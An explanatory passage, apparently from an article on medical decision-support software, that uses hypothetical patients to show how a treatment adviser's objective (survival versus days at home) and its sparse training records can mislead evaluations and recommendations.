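A trial that measured only survival would make the adviser look like a breakthrough. If every patient were like this man and usual care were the five-day plan, survival would rise from 25% to 45%, but days at home might not change.

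These safeguards might not catch software that recommends too little treatment because its records contain few patients like the one being treated. Its stated objective would look the same, but the outcomes shown on the screen would be wrong. To find this fault, developers would have to check how many similar patients had received each plan, then test the software's advice on new patients without showing it to their clinicians.

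Suppose a woman of 78 arrives with the same measurements and tells her doctors she wants every chance to live, even in a nursing home. For her, the software's first recommendation is right. If the company had responded to the man's case by replacing survival with days at home, the two plans would score about the same, even though the recommended one gives her a 20-percentage-point better chance of survival.
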